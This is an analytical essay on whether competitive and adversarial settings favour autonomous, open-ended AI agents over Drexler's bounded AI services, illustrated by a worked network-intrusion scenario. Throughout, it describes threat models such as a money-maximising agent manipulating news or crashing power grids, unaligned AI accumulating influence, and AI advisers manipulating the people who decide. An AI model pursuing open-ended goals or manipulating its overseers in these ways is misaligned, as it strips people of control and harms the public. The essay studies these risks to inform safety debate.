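# Do adversarial and competitive settings call for autonomous, goal-directed AI agents?

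## The claim and the terms it rests on

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the usual picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single machine can learn nearly any task and pursues its own goals. Drexler holds that a large collection of AI systems with limited jobs could do everything useful that such a machine could do. One objection is that competing against opponents in cyber defence, trading, bargaining and war may favour a system that pursues a goal continuously and acts without waiting for instructions. If so, somebody will have a reason to build such systems even if translation, medicine and engineering do not need them.

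Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to enter a company's network at 3 a.m., while the security staff are asleep. A monitoring program detects that the employee has never logged in at that hour and locks the account. Ten minutes later the intruder returns through the backup software's account and starts copying files slowly enough to pass for a backup.

The company could put one of three kinds of system on duty. The first is a program that wakes an engineer and waits for instructions. The second is a set of programs that carry out responses the staff approved in advance, such as locking an account or disconnecting a machine. The third is a system told to get intruders out and keep them out, which plans each step itself and changes its plan when the intruder changes methods. Under Drexler's model, approved responses should be enough if they are good enough and new ones arrive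 quickly enough. The objection is that they will fail against an intruder who keeps changing methods, and that the company will then want the system that plans for itself.

### What the services model holds

In this model, a service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, which ends once the text is translated. A very good translator might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives, but that knowledge doesn't give it a goal to pursue after the translation is done.

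Drexler draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom also argued that a wide range of goals would lead an intelligent agent to protect itself and gather resources, since both help it achieve nearly any goal. Drexler accepts both points but says the second applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that must translate a page in two seconds gains nothing by acquiring more computers next year, and developers who optimise it for the task will tend to remove any computation it spends on such plans.

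Services can work together, as in a self-driving car, where one component perceives the road, another plans a route and another steers, each supplying something the others need. Some services only coordinate other services. From here on, "pipeline" means a set of services linked so that an event, or the output of one service, triggers the next, within limits that people have set. At the company with the 3 a.m. intruder, a pipeline might run from a program that detects odd logins, to one that judges how serious they are, to one that locks accounts, with a rule that nothing may shut down the payment system without a manager's consent.

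A collection of narrow tools will sooner or later meet a task that none of them can do. Drexler replies that developing a new service is itself a task, and AI systems can take over its parts. They can interpret what the client wants, ask for clarification, propose designs, build and test them, monitor the result in use and upgrade it. A collection that includes these development services can extend itself to any task a client requests. In that sense, he argues, the collection as a whole already is general intelligence, although no single system in it is a general agent.

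He pictures this as a space of tasks, where similar tasks lie close together and services cover the space like tiles. Where a task falls into a gap, a deeper layer of development services produces a tile to fill it. This layer covers more ground but works more slowly, because the first use of a new service takes data, computation and time. The wait hardly matters to a client who wants a better translator, but it may matter a lot in the 3 a.m. case. If nobody foresaw theft disguised as a backup, the pipeline has no service to handle it, and the outcome depends on whether development services can fill that gap in four minutes or four days, which the picture does not settle.

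Drexler concludes from this that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", and he argues against two common beliefs. The first is that AI that improves AI must become a self-improving agent. He answers that research and development can speed up across many separate tools, with no central agent. The second is that general agents would be so useful that people could not resist building them. He answers that people want particular tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that services can do them. He also holds that military and economic competition do not in themselves call for open-ended, self-directed agents, which is the claim that the objection from adversarial settings disputes.

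Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in AGI, so he thinks a critic who names a job that only an agent could do has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent. This makes the thesis partly true by definition, and so harder to test than it looks. The remaining dispute is about feasibility, meaning whether services can do the job as fast, as well and as cheaply as an agent could when someone is trying to stop them.

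The model also allows for agents. A goal-directed agent is an AI system that chooses its own actions over time to bring about an outcome, and revises its plans as the situation changes. Drexler counts stable agents with defined tasks among the products that services can build, and he concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents. He thinks general, self-modifying agents with wide-ranging goals are unnecessary. An agent whose only task is to remove one intruder by morning might fit his model, so showing that network defence needs some kind of agent would not be enough to refute him.

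Drexler first circulated the text as a series of documents between December 2016 and November 2018. His examples are translators, vision systems and programs that play Go, but his list of services that developers could build as distinct systems also includes computer hacking, computer security and military strategy. He grants that the need for speed will push people to hand "tactical" decisions to machines in missile defence and trading, but he expects them to keep the strategic ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues instead that competition favours AI that acts over AI that only advises.

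### Why an opponent is more than a hard problem

Many difficult tasks involve no adversary. Weather is hard to predict and proteins are hard to model, but neither changes to defeat the people studying it. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) recounts that Anderson, in a paper with Roger Needham, coined the phrase "programming Satan's computer" for building systems that must withstand an adversary. Schneier uses "Murphy's computer" for the case where software only has to withstand random errors and mistakes, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. In a 1950 passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener similarly asked whether the scientist's enemy is a force opposed to order, which he called a Manichaean devil, or merely the absence of order, which he called an Augustinian one.

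How to measure a defence depends on whether it faces an opponent. Let L(π, x) be the loss that a defence π suffers under conditions x. In an environment that is hard but has no opponent, the conditions come from some distribution D that does not depend on π, and the sensible measure is the average loss over D. An opponent who has studied π chooses x in response to it. In the worst case, the loss is then the maximum of L(π, x) over every x the opponent can bring about, so a weakness that barely affects the average can decide the result.

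Suppose a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 variants of an attack. An attacker who can keep trying random variants and see the results will need 100 attempts on average (1 divided by 0.01) to find one that works, and will then keep using it. From then on, the filter's success rate against this attacker falls from 99% to zero, even though the filter hasn't changed.

Unlike weather, the attacker in this example can observe the defence and adapt to it. An opponent can also hide information and choose when to act. The intruder copies files slowly because fast copying looks like theft, and so partly shapes the evidence the defender sees. The intruder also chose 3 a.m. deliberately, and an attacker who has found a weakness can wait to use it until the night before a product launch.

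Some of the features Drexler counts as safety advantages seem to have drawbacks when a system is under attack. He argues that people can prevent AI services from colluding by building them as fixed functions, which cannot negotiate or adjust their behaviour to suit another system's purposes. But this also means they cannot adapt to what an intruder is trying to do. He also favours separating learning from use. A central process gathers experience from many copies of a system, improves it, and sends out a new version, so every client benefits from what is learned when one copy is attacked. Until the new version arrives, however, an attacker who finds a hole in one copy can exploit it in all the others.

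None of this shows that the defender needs an agent. The hundred attempts on the filter produce ninety-nine failures on average, and a defence that connects them can act before the successful attempt. Perhaps a service that reads the log every minute is enough to do this. Opponents are also limited, because each attempt uses up resources, they make mistakes, and many don't adapt while their old method still works on somebody else. Not every rival is wholly hostile. The other side in a negotiation hides its highest price but also wants a deal, and most participants in a market are indifferent to any particular trader. How much the defender needs to adapt depends on how much adaptation the opponent's resources allow, which varies from one contest to the next.

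### Three properties that "autonomous agent" runs together

People who say that competition demands autonomous agents may be referring to autonomy, persistence or an open-ended goal. Autonomy means that the system acts without a person approving each action. Persistence means that it runs continuously and carries information and plans from one episode to the next. An open-ended goal is an objective, such as "make money", with no fixed scope, stopping point or limit on the means. A system can have one of these without the others, as four simplified cases show.

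| System | Autonomy | Persistence | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No; it runs all the time but carries nothing forward | No |
| Missile-defence system, switched on with firing criteria that officers have set | Yes | Little; it follows a target during one engagement | No |
| Trading program with limits on what it may buy and how much it may lose | Yes | Yes; it carries holdings and price estimates from day to day | No |
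| Hypothetical money-maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat acts all night without anyone's approval and alarms no one, so autonomy alone cannot be what makes an AI agent alarming. The missile-defence system is far more dangerous because it could kill the wrong people in seconds, but that danger comes from the weapon and the chance of error. The system has no reason to acquire a second battery of missiles or to prevent the crew from switching it off. The trading program is closer to what people ordinarily mean by an agent, since its decisions today depend on what it did yesterday, but its owners have still set the limits at which it stops.

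Drexler's own example is the money-maximiser, a system driven by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that can read and write anywhere on the internet. Its objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, so it might bet that a share price will fall and then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Drexler thinks it possible, even likely, that people will build such agents, and he says they present particularly difficult problems. But he claims that nobody needs one to get the value that AI can provide.

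A system can also have persistence and an open-ended goal without autonomy. For example, an AI adviser could work towards the goal "make money" for years, with full memory of every earlier plan, while a person approves each trade. A faster rival might beat it because it has to wait for approval. Its owner could then remove the approval step and keep everything else, or could replace the adviser with the limited trading program. Either change would meet the need for speed, but only the first would produce a money-maximiser.

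Much of the argument about adversarial settings depends on whether a given contest rewards autonomy, persistence or open-ended goals. A contest that rewards only autonomy does little to undermine Drexler's model, because he has already conceded that point. Persistence is harder to reconcile with his model. He lists continuous existence among the assumptions that people carry over from biology, and says that engineers can instead start AI systems on demand. A defence that must keep track of a six-month intrusion needs some form of continuity, although a database might provide it. Open-ended goals would be the most serious problem for his model. If the side whose system has no fixed scope and no limit on its means reliably wins, then competition does push towards the kind of agent that Drexler calls unnecessary.

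Evidence for one property often gets cited as evidence for another, most often when somebody moves from "the machine must act in milliseconds" to "the machine must have goals of its own". To keep them apart, it helps to break the dispute into narrower questions:

- When a contest is too fast for human approval, are rules set in advance enough, or must the system also plan?
- Can a strategy that stays fixed after training beat the most skilled opponents, including those who have had time to study it?
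- If opponents keep changing, can developers retrain and replace services quickly enough, or does the deployed system have to learn by itself?
- Does a negotiator with a fixed mandate, such as a highest price, get worse deals than one that is free to redefine what is on the table?
- How much of a network's defence can people and services finish before an attack begins, and how much has to happen while the intruder is inside?
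- In war and business, does the pressure to delegate stop at fast choices within a plan, or does it reach the choice of the plan?
- What does an autonomous agent cost the side that uses it, in errors, in supervision and in new openings for attack?

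## The case that competition rewards autonomous agents

The argument that competition favours agents began as a reply to a stricter proposal than Drexler's. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to somebody else. Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, because agents get more done by not waiting for people and because acting makes them more intelligent.

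A tool in Karnofsky's sense only provides information, whereas Drexler's AI services can also act. Gwern's arguments therefore count against the services model only where they support persistence or open-ended goals, not just autonomy.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern thinks people want results and treat advice as a poor substitute. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is good for a few microseconds. A person who must approve each step also slows the whole process down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. Suppose human review takes a share r of the time for each decision, and software takes the rest. Making the software k times as fast speeds up the decision by a factor of

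1 / (r + (1 − r)/k),

which approaches 1/r as k grows. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If review is half of the decision time, infinitely fast software only doubles the speed. If review is 95% of it, the limit is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 times.

Removing the reviewer instead speeds up the decision by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of decision time spent on review. That doubles the speed when review takes half the time, and multiplies it by 20 when review takes 95%. A firm that starts with one second of computing and one second of review reaches 95% once its software is 19 times as fast, so the faster its software gets, the more speed it gains by removing the reviewer. Hiring more reviewers would let the firm make more decisions at once but wouldn't shorten any of them.

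The reviewer can also make the results worse. Gwern's evidence is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters did well by picking among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey (2022), in *Agenty AGI*, takes this as evidence that teams of people and services are a stopgap. But a chess program that no longer needs a partner still has a goal that ends with the game, so chess supports removing the approval step but provides little evidence about the other two properties.

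YouTube is a better example of a system that plans ahead. Gwern reports that it replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which also accounts for how a recommendation affects the user's later behavior. The project's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. But the new system beat a predictor, and nobody tested it against a set of bounded services with the same information.

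### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each test reveals only whether one point lies above or below it. If the points are drawn at random, the program needs roughly a thousand tests to get within 0.001. If it picks the points itself, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only ten tests, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In the general form that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

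Acting can also produce examples that no existing record contains. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. Go programs trained only on human games can have trouble with some very bad lines of play, because people avoid them and the games contain no examples of how to respond. An opponent who finds such a weakness can exploit it. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by predicting human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, draw the same lesson from its successor AlphaZero, which learned without human games. They argue that every action is also an experiment, since its outcome can contradict what the system expected.

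However, Gwern defines action broadly. His examples include a network selecting which parts of a sentence to focus on, the selection of training data, and robots moving in the world. A program that tests the middle of a range does not plan actions in the world and gains nothing by resisting shutdown. He also counts imitating recorded behaviour as reinforcement learning. By that definition, even a language model trained to predict existing text is evidence for the value of agency, which makes the claim hard to test.

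AlphaZero explored in practice games before it faced any outside opponent. A developer can likewise let a service explore during training and then deploy a fixed version. Learning by acting favors deploying an agent only when the lessons can't be learned outside the live contest. How the 3 a.m. intruder will respond to losing access to the backup account may be one such lesson.

### Whether an agent can always imitate a tool

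Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to take no action except answering questions, which makes it a tool. Every strategy available to a tool is therefore also available to an agent, so the agent's best strategy must be worth at least as much as the tool's. Where other actions help, the agent can do better.

This argument compares the best strategies that exist, while a developer has to use whatever strategy training finds. Gwern acknowledges this in a caveat, saying that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and must look far enough ahead for later gains to outweigh the losses from exploring. Suppose a network defence agent can take ten kinds of action in a situation where none of them helps. If it tries each one 20 times, at a cost of $1,000 in disrupted business per try, it spends $200,000 learning to do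 nothing, which the tool did from the start. That may be a small cost over ten years of steady conditions, but if an opponent changes methods every month, the agent may never finish learning which actions help.

The proof also assumes that everyone else treats an agent that holds back the same as a tool that cannot act. This is true of weather, which doesn't respond to what an agent could do, but it can fail with opponents. For example, a buyer who plainly cannot pay more than $100 may get a lower price than one who could pay $150 but says he won't. Being able to pay more can leave the second buyer worse off even if he never does, because the seller responds to what he could pay.

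### Human-level agents against people with tools

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues more broadly in *Agency* (2021) that once developers can build human-level agents, those agents will be able to beat humans using the tools of the day in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. He describes an agent as a learning system joined to a planner. The agent uses its gains to collect more data, money and computing power, which help it plan better and gain still more.

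*Why agents are powerful* (2022) argues that people with tools can't stay ahead of agents, because agents can use the same tools and an AI can do the person's remaining work faster and better. It compares the person to a passenger in a car, whose muscles would add nothing to the engine's power. Small differences in how quickly agents gather resources will also grow into large ones. For example, a business that grows by 10% a month will be three times as large after five years as one that started at the same size and grew by 8%.

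Much of this conclusion is already in the premise. If an AI does the person's part better, the person adds nothing, but it doesn't follow that an agent would beat a set of services run by other services without human involvement. The argument about gathering resources goes further because it gives a reason for open-ended goals. It applies to contests that last long enough for gains to compound and that let the winner reinvest them, which is truer of business than of defending one network overnight. Kokotajlo presents his view as an empirical claim and admits he has nothing like a proof or a decisive study. He left the series unfinished after six posts because he thought others were writing well on the same subject.

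### Tasks that do not come apart

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, objects to the model itself in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), arguing that many complex tasks don't divide easily into separate subtasks. To write the piece, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass the result to another to write about them.

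The 3 a.m. intrusion shows how dividing a task among services can cause an attack to be missed. Suppose an intruder appears on 1 in 1,000 nights, and each of three separate signs multiplies the odds of an intrusion by ten. One sign alone raises the probability to about 1%. All three together, if they are independent, raise it to about 50%. If each service has only one sign and reports only when the probability passes 10%, none of them will report, though a system with all three signs would have good reason to wake somebody. Engineers could fix this by passing the raw evidence to a service that combines it, but only if they know in advance which evidence to pass on.

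Ngo argues that people aren't clever enough to specify the best modules or the best connections between them, though he doesn't object to modules themselves. He thinks a system that has to be comprehensible to people will lose to one that learns its own structure. He points out that end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole path from input to output, already beats other approaches on fairly simple tasks. McCluskey replies that comprehensible parts are sometimes easier to debug and build on, though he is "unwilling to bet" that this will keep human-controlled services competitive.

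Ngo's other argument is about efficiency. If many services need the same faculties, it would be cheaper to put those faculties into one system, especially one that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do and needs no retraining. He expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will work harder at improving themselves. But a unified system need not have goals of its own. One large model can translate a page, check a log and stop after each job. Its efficiency counts against having many separate systems more than against bounded tasks, and the drive to self-improvement comes from the open-ended goal that Ngo has assumed. (He also argues that a collection of services would itself come to resemble an agent, which is a separate objection.)

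### Delay and the pursuit of money

Drexler wants people to break a job like curing cancer into narrower goals that they can check, rather than give an AI the whole job and leave it to proceed alone. McCluskey guessed in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) that the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months, and that most people would accept this. He couldn't think of a realistic case where delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, although he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. A commenter replied with the example of high-speed stock trading, where programs already act faster than people can supervise them, and mentioned the 2010 Flash Crash as a possible example of the harm.

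McCluskey agreed in 2022 that people are too slow for this work, but proposed ways to limit the trading program. Its developers could finish all the learning and strategic decisions before it starts trading. They could also train it to respond only to patterns in numbers, or judge it only on the next number it produces. He expects that such designs would usually bring the same benefits as a program told to maximise returns over a long period, though he gives no trading results to support this. If he is right, the slowness of human traders is a reason to let the program act autonomously, but not to give it a long-term goal.

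Another commenter, replying to Drexler's 2023 review of his own report, gave a reason for open-ended goals other than speed. An agent like Drexler's money-maximiser would be enormously valuable to its owner in an economy that rewards rent-seeking, which means capturing existing wealth without producing more. On this view, services can do all the productive work, but they don't serve someone who simply wants more money, because that person has no particular task to hand over. Finding the opportunity is most of the job. The owner still has reason to use the agent even though society gains nothing from its success.

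The owner could instead ask a service for a list of opportunities and choose among them, but this takes attention. Using an imaginary pizza company as an example, McCluskey reckoned that he could control policy himself with a few hundred employees, though it would take most of his time. With thousands, he would have to leave many decisions to their judgement. As an investor in many companies, he would mostly reward future profit and make little effort to predict how much they spend on research and development. People already give organisations fairly open-ended goals when close supervision would take too much effort, although laws, creditors and auditors still limit what those organisations can do.

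Gwern writes that people want trading software to be "a money pump spitting cash at us". McCluskey doesn't want an AI choosing a money pump for him, because it probably wouldn't distinguish a scheme that fails gracefully from one that collapses as Bernie Madoff's did. But he admits that he would probably have chosen a dangerous one himself when he was less experienced. This supports Gwern's argument, which requires only that some people want such an agent, wisely or not.

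### How a few adopters could press the rest

Gwern expects preferences to differ enough that some people will inevitably choose agents. If those people start winning, even rivals who would prefer that nobody used agents have to copy them or fall behind. Ngo adds that global coordination to prevent this is hard and that people are generally bad at it.

There is certainly demand for agents of some kind. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the laboratories' work on agents to business sense and to what users want. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents, though exploring implies little commitment. They also note that people still set most of these systems' goals and let them choose only the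 sub-goals and plans. The survey is therefore evidence of demand for delegation, but it provides hardly any evidence that developers want agents with open-ended goals.

A few adopters change a market faster when their advantage is larger. Suppose agents start with 1% of the business, and the ratio of their business to everyone else's doubles each year. They will have half the market in under seven years. If the ratio grows by 20% a year, it will take about 25. But if mistakes, supervision and legal liability cost more than the agents' speed earns, the ratio shrinks and most users give up. Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software ran up losses faster than people could intervene, illustrates both the pressure to remove people and the danger of doing so.

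The advantage also has to come from more than autonomy, because rivals can copy autonomy by dropping their own approval step. The adopters' gains must hurt everyone else, too. In a market with room for several suppliers, a cautious firm might earn less than its rivals and still survive, whereas a country that loses a war may not survive.

Finally, the argument requires that nobody with the power to stop the adopters is willing to do so. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worries about failures that hit many systems at once, such as the hacking of a drone fleet, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. McCluskey estimated in 2022 that human-level services would arrive between a few months and a decade before human-level systems with broad goals, if the leading developers were fairly responsible.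 In 2019 he had suggested watching for whether developers find that they must give their systems broad goals to compete, which would mean that something is wrong with the services model.

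## The case that bounded services are enough

Drexler answers the argument from competition in a short section of his 2019 report by distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. Tactical decisions are fast choices within a plan, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade, and he expects competitors to hand them to AI wherever it decides better than people, counting both speed and quality. Strategic decisions are slower choices of the plan itself, and he argues that people can keep making these with little disadvantage.

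### Why strategy can wait

A strategic plan guides action over a long time, so Drexler thinks its quality matters more than how quickly people choose it. If a company keeps a security plan for two years, a week of discussion takes about 1% of that time, and is worth the delay if it makes the plan slightly more than 1% better. But if a missile will arrive in ten minutes, five minutes of discussion takes half the time available to respond.

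Both cases depend on how long a decision takes relative to how long it stays useful. An opponent can change that ratio, which complicates Drexler's argument. If intruders make every security plan obsolete within two weeks, the week of discussion takes up at least half the plan's useful life, and a choice that looked strategic becomes tactical.

People can choose a strategy slowly and still act on it fast, because a strategy can include instructions for events that haven't happened yet. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over years and decades and which provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. A standing policy is a rule, approved in advance, that specifies which action follows which event. People do most of the deliberating while writing the rule. Nuclear strategy is a favourable example, though, because planners had decades to study a fairly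 small number of possible attacks. A company's security staff have to prepare for more kinds of attack, and the kinds change faster.

Drexler next argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. At the company with the 3 a.m. intruder, it might offer to disconnect the backup server, which stops the theft but loses the night's backup, or to limit the server's connection, which slows the theft but keeps the backup. It would leave out shutting down the whole network if that stopped the theft no better than disconnecting the one server and also lost a day's orders. This is the Pareto criterion, which drops an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. The system can narrow the choice this way without knowing how the manager weighs a lost backup against lost files.

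An adviser could still manipulate the person who chooses. Drexler thinks developers can avoid this by training it to predict what would happen if each option were chosen, and not rewarding it for getting an option chosen. He admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A firm that buys whichever adviser its managers find most convincing could lose control of its strategy even though the managers still approve the decisions.

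Drexler expects that profound surprises requiring large-scale strategic changes at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly if leaders have already planned with superintelligent advice. If one does occur, a leader could make a "quick, gut choice" from a menu of excellent options, or the approved strategy could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

Both fallbacks weaken human control. Someone who has ten seconds to choose among plans can't understand them in time, so she keeps her authority but adds little judgement. A rule that allows whatever an emergency requires lets the machine set strategy until the emergency is over. Rare surprises can also do more damage in total than common attacks. If one attack in 200 is a surprise and does 1,000 times the damage of an ordinary attack, surprises cause about five-sixths of all damage. And an opponent will look for attacks that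 the plan doesn't cover.

Finally, Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them. The higher the level of the decisions they hand over to AI, the more they risk and the less they gain, unless they are highly confident that it will choose as they would wish. This prediction about people can be checked against how armed forces behave.

In 2023 Drexler described "open agency", which keeps roles such as planning, deciding, doing and auditing separate. He thinks it best suits work that needs many skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts this with work that individuals do in fast decision cycles. Expelling an intruder from a network at 3 a.m. looks more like individual work, although securing the network beforehand looks more like building a factory. Drexler also explains that the roles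 don't need separate systems. One large model could fill several of them, which partly answers Ngo's complaint that separate services would duplicate the same faculties.

### The 3 a.m. intrusion as a pipeline

The company could apply these ideas by linking a detector, a classifier, a standing policy, a way to call an engineer, and services that build new detectors. The numbers that follow are invented.

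The detector scores every login, flagging 95% of hostile ones and 1% of innocent ones. With 2,000 logins a night and an intruder on one night in 100, it raises about 2,000 false alarms for each real one. If the company locked an account at every alarm, it would lock out about 20 employees a night.

A classifier therefore checks each alarm against other records, such as which device the employee normally uses and whether she is travelling. If it forwards 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 20 false alarms remain for each real one. The intruder can defeat this step by making the evidence look ordinary, for example by working from the employee's own laptop.

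At 4%, the right response depends on what a mistake would cost. Locking the account saves $4,000 on average if it would prevent a $100,000 theft, while locking out an innocent employee costs perhaps $50 of her time. Shutting down the payment system might cost $200,000 and would be a mistake 24 times out of 25. The staff have therefore approved a standing policy under which the pipeline locks a suspicious account at once but shuts down the payment system only if a manager consents. It locks the account at 3:01 without waking anyone.

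At 3:11 the intruder comes back through the backup software's account. Backups normally run at night and move large amounts of data, so the only clue is the unfamiliar address the files are going to. If we suppose this multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 20, the probability on an ordinary night would rise from 1% to about 17%. If the pipeline has stored the earlier alarm, the probability starts at 4% and rises to about 45%. A policy that limits backup traffic once the probability passes 30% will therefore work only if the services share a record of the night's events and someone thought to include a check on where backups go.

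The pipeline then wakes an engineer, who needs 20 minutes to get to her computer and understand the situation. In that time the intruder would take two gigabytes at 100 megabytes a minute, but only a twentieth as much if the policy has already cut the connection to five megabytes a minute. A limited and reversible response reduces the harm from waiting for a person. But an intruder who understands the policy could set off so many alarms that the engineer stops answering, or trigger the limit to prevent a real backup before destroying the originals.

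Overnight, development services use the logs to build a detector for theft disguised as a backup, and test it on three months of real backups. The staff approve it in the morning. The detector comes too late to protect the files already stolen, and it may have learned to recognise this intruder's address rather than his method. If the whole process takes six hours, the company lacks a matching detector less than 1% of the time when intruders change methods once a month, but three-quarters of the time when they change methods every eight hours.

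This pipeline is autonomous, and its shared record gives it some persistence, but it has no open-ended goal. Its weakest point is the one Ngo identified, which is that people had to know beforehand which evidence the services should combine. A system that planned for itself might have chosen to check the backup address at 3:11.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

A side whose pipelines stop every intruder could still lose in the long run if its rivals' agents keep gathering money and power, as Kokotajlo expects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a reason to think people could keep up. His strategy-stealing assumption concerns unaligned AI, whose goals differ from those of the people who are supposed to control it. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would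 gain them a similar amount of flexible influence, which they could decide later how to use.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any move and then use that same strategy. Christiano likewise imagines an AI that serves people finding a plan in the same way as the unaligned AI, rather than people watching the unaligned AI and copying it. If the plan is to earn money, the AI that serves people can earn it by the same means and pay it into a different account.

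In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, all 100 parties should, by symmetry, end up with equal influence, so people would keep 99% of it. He credits this step to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

He also lists about ten ways in which the assumption can fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build smart AI but not AI that serves them. Building the smartest possible AI is then a good strategy only for someone who shares that AI's goals. Other failures arise because people are vulnerable in ways that an AI may not be. An AI that doesn't depend on ecosystems can threaten to destroy them, and clever persuasion can change what people want. A small party that doesn't care whether the world survives can also demand an even split from a majority that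 does.

People also spend much of their wealth on things other than influence. If the AI invests everything and people invest only a tenth of what they have, its 1% competes with their 9.9%, so it gets about 9% of the influence. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but that it is close enough to use while studying how it fails. He adds that a large majority can often stop a minority instead of matching its strategy.

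Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how this could work with the kind of AI that Christiano wanted to build, which stays under its user's control by serving the user's short-term preferences. He doubted that such an AI could match one that plans far ahead for its own goal. He compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman program. Even if he knew that the program was getting into better positions, he couldn't stop it unless he let a program of his own, which played to win, make every decision.

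Christiano replied that a short-term preference could be as broad as wanting the AI to make money while keeping its user in control of the company and the profits. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment. He thought Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples belonged to a step in training, and that the user's preferences on reflection were what mattered. The discussion ended without agreement.

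Dai's chess example barely weakens the services view, because a program that plays one game to win and then stops is a bounded service. The person using it gives up only the right to approve each move. Christiano's reply is harder to fit into Drexler's model. Making money for a user who stays in control has no natural stopping point, and the AI chooses most of the means. An AI that let people keep up in this way would come close to having an open-ended goal, although that goal would include leaving its user in charge.

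The strategy-stealing assumption concerns who ends up with influence, not how to design a system. People might match an unaligned agent by using services or loyal agents of their own, or by passing a law. If the assumption holds, a rival's success with an agent doesn't prove that everyone else must give up control to compete, which helps Drexler's case. It helps less when the two sides have different jobs, since a company can't protect its files by stealing an intruder's files.

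### Agents and tools as specialists

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thinks agents and tools are better understood as specialists than as competitors. He agrees that agents are useful and doesn't think humans must always approve each step. But he argues that training a model to predict static data, such as existing text, is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, and he calls the resulting model an "intelligence forklift". He estimates that 99.9% of the computation in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, went into this predictor and the rest into a light adapter that makes it a useful chatbot.

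If Barak is right, agents needn't be much more intelligent than services, since developers can build both from the same predictor. Chai and Railton disagree. They regard agency as a core part of how AI systems become more intelligent, and argue that its advantages for learning and problem-solving drove the development of intelligence in nature. Evolution shows that agency can lead to intelligence, but GPT-3.5 gained considerable intelligence by learning to predict text.

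Barak's figure describes only one generation of models, and a developer who spends more on reinforcement learning will get a different split. Even a small adapter could decide a contest if it lets the system act at the right moment. If turning a predictor into an agent takes so few resources, more people will be able to do it, which strengthens Gwern's argument that some of them will.

### Drexler's restatement in 2025 and 2026

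By 2023 Drexler accepted that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He still saw no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent was worth more than a set of task-focused ones. He has since developed the alternative in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, he describes how AI could take on large projects. Competing AI models propose plans, and people choose among them, advised by other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitoring systems report to people, who can revise the plan. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he interprets the spread of "agentic" AI in much the same way, as models directing specialised agents. People still choose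 the strategy, as in his 2019 report.

The January essay also suggests a way to find surprises before an opponent does. AI systems inside a sealed simulation would search for military strategies for gaining power or causing destruction, while competing systems looked for ways to stop them. This could make surprises rarer if the simulation resembles the real contest closely enough.

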